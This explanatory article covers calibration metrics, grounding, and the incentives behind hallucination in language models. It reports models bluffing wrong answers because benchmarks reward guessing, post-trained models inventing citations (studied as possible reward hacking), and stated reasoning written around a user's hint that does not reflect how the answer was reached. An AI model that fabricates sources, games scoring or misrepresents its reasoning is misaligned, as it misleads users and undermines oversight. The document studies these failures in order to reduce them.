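# Uncertainty quantification and grounded reasoning in language models

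## The basic concepts of confidence, calibration and grounding

A language model is a program that continues text. Its answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong, and researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination. Research on uncertainty quantification tries to measure how likely each answer is to be right. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work had shown that such measures can detect hallucinations, and this result motivates much of the field. Related research on grounding ties a claim or a step of reasoning to something outside the model that a person or a program can check, such as a document, a program's output or a formal proof.

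Both efforts help users decide when to rely on a particular answer, a decision they cannot make from accuracy alone. If two models are each right nine times in ten but just one marks its doubtful answers, only that model lets a user catch the errors.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

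$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns a probability of 0.75 to Canberra, 0.20 to Sydney and 0.05 to Melbourne. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time, so it always yields Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five yields Sydney. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently, and many methods measure uncertainty by how much its answers vary.

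These are probabilities of wordings, so inferring anything about truth from them takes care. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.36. Researchers often correct for length by using $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 in this example.

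The probabilities result from two stages of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good replies, and then often on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the final answer can replace human judgement. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, attributes a growing part of recent capability gains to post-training.

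### Confidence and where to read it

Confidence is a number or phrase meant to express how likely an answer is to be correct. Much of the literature treats uncertainty as simply the reverse of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) instead applies "uncertainty" to the question and the model's whole spread of possible answers, and "confidence" to one particular answer. In the Australian example, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is about 0.99 bits whichever city is drawn, close to that of a fair coin toss. The confidence is 0.75 if the answer is Canberra and 0.20 if it is Sydney. Because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely answer, a model can have low uncertainty about a question and still produce an answer that deserves little confidence.

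*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists several sources of information about a model's confidence: its token probabilities, the confidence it states in its output ("I am 80% sure"), which is called verbalised confidence, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These sources can disagree. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities, which most users don't see, and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

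Two hybrid measures recur in the literature. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it gives one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) obtains both from the probabilities of two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options. It also gives a widely applicable warning that neither score, although it lies between 0 and 1, is a probability of being correct until someone has recalibrated it on questions with known answers.

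### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its observed accuracy. Write $\hat p$ for the confidence and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one. Perfect calibration then means that, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

If a model gives ten answers, each with 70% confidence, and seven are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated on those answers. But the scores don't help identify the three wrong answers, because all ten scores are the same. They lack discrimination, the degree to which a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The four standard measures give very different results for this example.

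**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap over the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin. For the ten answers, the ECE is 0. The ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and authors seldom justify their choice of edges. Some also report a version with equal numbers of answers in each bin as a check.

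**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the ten answers score $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The score also splits into two parts. With the answers grouped by their exact confidence, it equals

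$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the calibration part. The second, called refinement, shrinks as each group gets closer to all right or all wrong. In the example, the calibration part is zero, so the whole 0.21 is refinement.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. For each possible threshold one computes the share of correct answers at or above it (the true-positive rate) and the share of wrong answers at or above it (the false-positive rate), plots the first against the second, and takes the area under the curve. This area has a simpler reading:

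$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat p^{+} > \hat p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\hat p^{+} = \hat p^{-})$$

where $\hat p^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly drawn correct answer and $\hat p^{-}$ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that the correct answer of the pair has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With seven right and three wrong answers there are 21 such pairs, every one a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5, the value of random guessing.

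**The risk-coverage curve** describes what happens when a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the fraction of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]}$$

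The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold rises. The area under the curve (AURC) is lower when the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence answers. If all confidences are equal, abstaining on some questions amounts to dropping answers at random, so the expected risk stays at 30% however few answers remain.

The table adds two invented scorers for the same ten answers. The "sharp" scorer assigns 0.90 to each right answer and 0.20 to each wrong one; the "inflated" scorer assigns 0.98 and 0.92, respectively. ECE uses ten equal bins, and AURC is the average risk over the ten possible levels of coverage.

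| Scorer | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 1 | 0.065 |
| Inflated | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.065 |

The flat scorer has the best ECE, though almost anyone would prefer the sharp one. The inflated scorer has a perfect AUROC, though a reader who trusted its 92% scores would be wrong every time. Halving the bin width would also raise its ECE from 0.26 to 0.29, with no change in the model. Even perfect ranking leaves AURC above zero, because three of the ten answers are wrong and full coverage includes them. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, which complicates comparisons between models.

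The inflated scorer is much easier to fix than the flat one. Some questions with known answers can show that a score of 0.98 means an answer is almost certainly right and 0.92 means it is almost certainly wrong. Relabelling scores in this way doesn't help the flat scorer. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern after applying isotonic regression, a method that remaps scores without reversing their order. ECE fell by about half, from 0.325 to 0.164, while AURC barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

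Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or how well confidence scores rank answers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale but can still rank answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment, where people act on the number itself. Which property matters more depends on who uses the score. An engineer with labelled data can correct the scale but needs good ranking to start from, while a patient who reads "90% sure" has no way to correct the number.

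Public reports on language models often omit calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

All four measures also depend on the quality of the correctness labels. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check. For free-form answers, one team may require an exact match with a reference, while another may use a second model to judge whether the meanings match, so the same confidence scores can produce different results. A single label is even harder to define for long answers that are partly right.

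### Two sources of uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can have different causes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or evidence could supply. For example, a model may never have seen the date of an obscure battle. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world itself. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which a model cannot answer, however much it is trained, unless the user names the country. The boundary between the two kinds depends on the available information, since the question is no longer ambiguous once the user names the country. The standard measures score both kinds alike, although they have different remedies, such as looking up the date of the battle or asking the user which country they mean. Telling the two kinds apart from a model's outputs is a separate research problem.

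### Grounding and three kinds of failure

A reader can use a well-calibrated confidence score to judge how often to expect errors, but not to check a particular answer. Grounding is meant to make that check possible. Its central relation is support, and a source supports a claim when the source, as given, establishes it. Suppose a model reads a company's annual report and writes that revenue rose by 12%, adding a short calculation. Three things can go wrong, and each can happen without the others.

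- **The claim is false.** Revenue in fact rose by 8%. Checking this takes knowledge of the world, and the annual report may not be enough, because it could contain a misprint. In that case the claim would have support and still be false.
- **The source does not support the claim.** The report gives no growth figure and no numbers from which to derive one. The 12% may be true all the same, if the model picked it up in pretraining. Checking this means comparing the claim with the text, whatever the actual revenue was.
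- **The stated reasoning did not produce the answer.** The calculation is sound and the figure correct, but the model took the 12% from a hint in the user's question and wrote the calculation around it. Neither the facts nor the source would reveal this. One has to test the model, for example by changing the hint or a step of the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes.

The field blurs these distinctions by using "faithfulness" in two senses. Many authors call a claim that conflicts with its source a "faithfulness hallucination". Others use "faithfulness" for the match between a model's stated reasoning and what actually produced its answer, which is the narrower and more useful sense. "Support" is the clearer word for the relation between a claim and its source.

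*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, distinguishes two aspects of grounding. Contextual support is whether the document supports the answer, and causal reliance is whether the model used the document or answered from what it had learned in training. An answer can agree with a document the model did not use. Liang and colleagues note that most methods meant to detect reliance can be tested only against labels for support.

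### What reliable self-knowledge would require

Self-knowledge, in the practical sense, is a model's ability to tell what it knows and can do, report it, and act on it. This requires an internal signal that tracks correctness, a report that matches the signal, and behaviour based on that signal.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86, even in a model of one billion parameters. This is far better than chance, but when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong one still scored higher about one time in seven at the high end of that range and more than one time in four at the low end.

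Work collected in *Don't Ask* (2026) finds that a model's verbalised confidence clusters in narrow, high ranges and agrees only weakly to moderately with its token probabilities. A user who sees "90%" on nearly every answer therefore gets little of the information in those probabilities.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared verbalised confidence with a calibrated score from token probabilities in four models. Verbalised confidence predicted correctness less well than the token-based score, but each measure improved the prediction of whether a model would abstain (decline to answer) beyond what the other provided. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly found that confidence stated at the start was more closely related to a model's later choice to answer or abstain than to correctness. A model's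 stated confidence can therefore agree with its behaviour while both are poorly related to correctness. Such a model looks consistent and self-aware, but it will act decisively on its mistakes.

A model can also make the wrong choice between answering and abstaining even when it knows how likely the answer is to be correct. To test this separately, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows the model a candidate answer, states that it is correct with probability $c$, gives a scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. Under the 0.75 rule, a model should give the answer at 80% and withhold it at 70%. Because the prompt supplies the probability, a wrong choice can't be explained by the model not knowing its own reliability.

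An outside program can supply some of this without the model's involvement by reading the signal and blocking any answer whose signal falls below a threshold. The combined system may then be quite reliable, but the model has gained no self-knowledge, and the arrangement works only where someone has access to the signal.

### Where methods look for uncertainty

Liang and colleagues classify methods by where in the model's computation they read the signal. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector of numbers that passes through a series of layers. At every layer, components called attention heads and feed-forward networks read the vector and add an update to it. The model then converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Their survey defines four "lenses" on this process, ordered from the inside outwards.

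| Lens | What it reads | Typical method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Updates from single components, including attention patterns | Classifier on how much attention goes to the supplied document | Full internals |
| Representational | The vector itself, or hidden state | Probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness | Full internals |
| Distributional | Token probabilities | Entropy or average log-probability | Usually token probabilities |
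| Semantic | Spread over meanings | Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning | Often only the text |

Verbalised confidence falls under the semantic lens because it is expressed in words. The survey also sorts methods by what they vary between runs (the sampled answer, the wording of the question or the model's weights) and by what they add from outside the model, such as a trained probe.

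Each lens determines the next one out but loses information, because many combinations of updates add up to the same vector and many wordings share one meaning. Whether the loss matters depends on the question. On an opinion question, token probabilities may be spread over a dozen phrasings of the same view, and the differences that the semantic lens discards are unimportant. On a mathematics problem, every sampled answer may be the same wrong number. The spread of meanings is then close to zero, while the hidden state may still show uncertainty.

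To measure this loss in practice, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on features from each lens, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and three open 2024 models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA's trivia questions, AUROC for correctness rose from 0.871 at the semantic lens to 0.884, 0.908 and 0.910 at successive lenses inwards. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, it rose only from 0.796 to 0.807. These gains are small, and larger current models might behave differently. The hidden state helped most with confident errors, which are the hardest to detect from the output.

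The choice therefore depends largely on the resources available. Methods that compare the meanings of answers need many sampled answers per question, whereas a probe runs in a single pass but needs access to the model's internals and, usually, labelled examples. Most methods that look further inside the model still estimate something defined at the output, including 34 of the 41 representational methods and 25 of the 28 structural ones. Of the 159 papers, 11 address grounding and 146 test whether a score predicts correctness. Of those 146, 81 report only ranking measures.

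## Why training and scoring produce confident errors

Language models often state wrong answers as firmly as right ones, even when their token probabilities partly indicate which answers are doubtful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to two stages of development. Pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if every training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Post-training could teach the model to decline questions about such facts, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives no credit for declining. The paper supports the claim about pretraining with a theorem and the claim about scoring with a short calculation and an assumption about what developers respond to, and that assumption is much harder to test.

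### From writing text to judging it

The theorem connects generating valid text to deciding whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model must generate errors if its probabilities separate valid texts from errors poorly.

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts $\mathcal{V}$, which include "I don't know", and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability, and the pretrained model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. The model's error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that it generates a text in $\mathcal{E}$.

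The classification task is called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its examples are training texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as the classifier: one labels a text valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and an error otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of examples that this rule mislabels, Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

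where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the model places above the threshold.

The factor of two follows from considering each kind of classifier mistake separately. An error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the classification task, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share $q$ of the training text, this adds $q/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. When the model's output resembles its training text, about $q$ of that output also falls below the threshold. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts fall below it, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they account for only a little of this output and the rest must be errors.

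The two correction terms measure how far off this reasoning can be. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday question, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ compares the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because, if the model gave the texts in $\mathcal{T}$ too much total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor below one and renormalising would reduce the training loss. The size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor equals $\delta$, so $\delta$ is zero when the model is at a minimum of the loss.

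A second version of the theorem covers questions and their answers. It replaces the ratio with the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier mislabels 10% of examples and $\delta$ is zero, the model must give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time ($0.20 - 2/364$).

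The proof applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text. It doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues noted in the paper's preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The theorem also explains why models make some kinds of error more than others. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell right spellings from wrong ones and rarely misspells. Models make more errors about birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern.

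### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the amount of error depends on how often each fact occurs in the training data. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by drawing the right answer to each question at random, independently of all the others, so that nothing but having seen the answer helps. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

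$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

The bound relies on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of a sample that occurs exactly once to estimate the chance that the next draw will be something new. If one in five birthday mentions in a corpus is the only mention of that person's birthday, then about one in five further mentions would concern a birthday absent from the corpus, which no algorithm could learn from it. With $\mathrm{sr} = 0.20$, a hundred million training examples and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 18%. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the bound drops to about 8%.

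"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is slightly loose, because the singleton rate in the theorem counts mentions, not people. Suppose a corpus mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. A fifth of the birthdays appear once, but they account for only 20 of 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. The theorem's error rate also gives more weight to birthdays that come up often, so a test that asked about each person once could find a much higher error rate than the bound suggests.

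Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The text reflects how often its writers declined to answer, and their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* illustrates the failure with a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, the model outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that response appears in the training distribution and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

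The singleton bound does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a lower bound near zero allows any amount of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents the facts poorly, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Their clearer example of a poor model is letter counting, which is hard for models because they read tokens instead of letters. In their preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, got it right. Neither version of the paper tests the explanation for references,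 which remains a conjecture.

### Why guessing wins when errors cost nothing

Post-training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain because of how benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

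*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) qualifies the scoring argument. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gains from guessing, because one of the options must be right. On an open question, it gains only if it has some information about the answer. A blind guess at a researcher's dissertation title has practically no chance of being right, so the incentive to invent one is tiny. The argument is therefore strongest when the model can narrow down the answer but can't be sure of it.

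This kind of scoring is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a hallucination.

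Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In the run reported in *Nature*, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports somewhat different figures for the pair but the same ranking.

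### Charging for errors and stating the charge

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Answering then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, and this is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold $t$ of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 beside 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Awarding 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error gives the same thresholds without negative scores. Answering then earns $p$ on average, and abstaining earns $t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the original scores of 1, 0 and $-L$, so the two schemes reward the same behaviour.

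Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on a number that neither was given. If it is stated, the best policy is always to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. They also want to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already report, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many accuracy scores.

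When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check to find out whether scoring affects the appeal of a technique that reduces hallucination. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers ran four models on all of SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without the check, and with and without a stated scoring rule. Each cell in the table gives the mean score without the check and then with it.

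| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

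With no penalty and no stated rule, the score is plain accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the penalty-1 score. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut this share from 28% to 9% and lowered the share of correct answers by ten percentage points. It therefore removed about two wrong answers for every right one, but a developer who looks only at accuracy sees only the drop in correct answers.

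With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55. Comparing this rise with the fall from 0.71 to 0.61 can mislead, because both the penalty and the wording of the prompt changed. When the same penalty applied but the model wasn't told about it, the check still raised the score, from 0.43 to 0.52, so penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also improved scores without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

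The small gains under a stated rule with no penalty for wrong answers come from a second attempt and are not evidence about abstention. Under that rule, the model should never abstain, so the check was replaced with a prompt that picks the better of two answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check. Each would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at penalty 3, and fewer than 90% at penalty 9, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only above those thresholds. The models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect. The check improved the scores at both penalties.

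The authors take the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model could also score below zero because it estimates its chances fairly but fails to apply the rule and answers anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires a test that supplies the probability in the prompt, such as the one in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The experiment also used default settings, so it is a poor basis for ranking the four models. It shows which technique a given score would favour, but nobody trained a model on the new scores, so it does not show how much hallucination would fall if developers adopted one.

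### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, is compatible with a 2025 OpenAI post that lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception. OpenAI's reason is that models can abstain when uncertain. The 2024 theorem concerns pretrained models and arbitrary facts, in a setting with no questions and no option to abstain. The preprint behind the post, by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues, adds questions and the option to abstain, and concludes that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight after pretraining.

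The counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. By Theorem 1, such a program must have a large $\delta$ wherever classification is hard, and this one does because it does not imitate the training text.

In these theorems, a model is "calibrated" if the probabilities it gives to texts match the frequencies of texts in the training data, at least at one threshold. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than human writers do is badly calibrated in the theorems' sense, but it can still be right on exactly 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model that avoids errors and whose confidence matches its accuracy.

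Abstaining makes a model less useful. The database program, for example, avoids errors by refusing to answer almost every question. The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. They show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. None of these theorems determines how often a real model must abstain to reach a given error rate, which depends on how well it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

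Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, dispute the claim that models can abstain. They argue that a transformer must continue the text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and carry no information about what the model knows, so rewarding abstention gives it no way to tell when to abstain. They conclude that only an outside system that checks claims can eliminate hallucination. They report that in their own earlier experiments, one such system, the Licensing Oracle, prevented every false answer by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking those that failed.

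The argument about continuing the text is weak, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and the authors accept that a model can learn to produce it. Their claim about probabilities is too strong. Token probabilities separate right from wrong answers well above chance, and so did the models' agreement with themselves in the SimpleQA experiment. A model can use such a signal to decide when to answer, whether or not the signal amounts to knowledge. But the signal is imperfect, and no reward can make a model abstain on an error that looks exactly like its correct answers. An external check can catch such an error if someone has a store of facts that covers the question. The Licensing Oracle closely resembles the database program in the preprint. The two teams use the idea to reach different conclusions, that hallucination is avoidable and that a transformer can't avoid it alone, but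 both can be true.

### Whether scoring is the cause

Even if accuracy scores reward guessing, trained models may guess for other reasons. The scores could influence models in two ways. Developers may use them to choose among models and techniques, or may train directly on benchmark-style rewards. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes the second case for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers use GSM8K for reinforcement learning, any response without the matching number earns nothing, so admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. This supports the idea that training rewards influence guessing, but does not show how much of the hallucination in commercial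 models they cause.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested why models invent references and got a mixed result. He notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight checkpoints (versions of models saved at different stages of training). Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure but real ones, and the rest for sources that don't exist. A model is unlikely to recall a source in either of the last two cases, but the honest answer differs. Naboulsi reasoned that if incentives drive fabrication, post-training should increase it most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. If missing knowledge alone explains fabrication, models should behave similarly on obscure and non-existent sources.

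Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised it by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. This difference was smaller but still present when the citation prompt was compared with one that asked only for an answer of similar length. Naboulsi had predicted in advance that the rise would concentrate where fabrication was most tempting, but it did not, and adding three more checkpoints gave the same null result.

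He concludes that incentives may be responsible but that the study doesn't prove it. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that supplies references because a user asked for them would produce much the same pattern. The rates are also uncertain because a language model with web search judged whether each reference existed. Its search worked poorly for part of the study, so it sometimes marked real works as invented. One person checked its labels. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare how often they invent sources.

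In these results, the base models fabricated little and the post-trained models a great deal. This also fits poorly with a simple reading of the two-stage account, in which pretraining creates errors and post-training merely fails to remove them. The results are consistent with the theorem, which bounds errors only on text like the training text, where few passages respond to a request for sources. According to the preprint, post-training may also make some hallucinations worse. Pretraining theory may therefore explain little about references, for which its singleton bound is already weak.

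### Questions without a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited because users rarely name a confidence threshold. Someone who asks what an acronym stands for may welcome a guess, while someone who asks how many people a lift can carry may not. A model that followed every stated threshold perfectly would still have to infer from context how harmful an error would be, or use a default that its developer chose. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated but context-specific penalties, which are closer to ordinary use, could measure this ability, though it is difficult to assign a penalty to each kind of harm.

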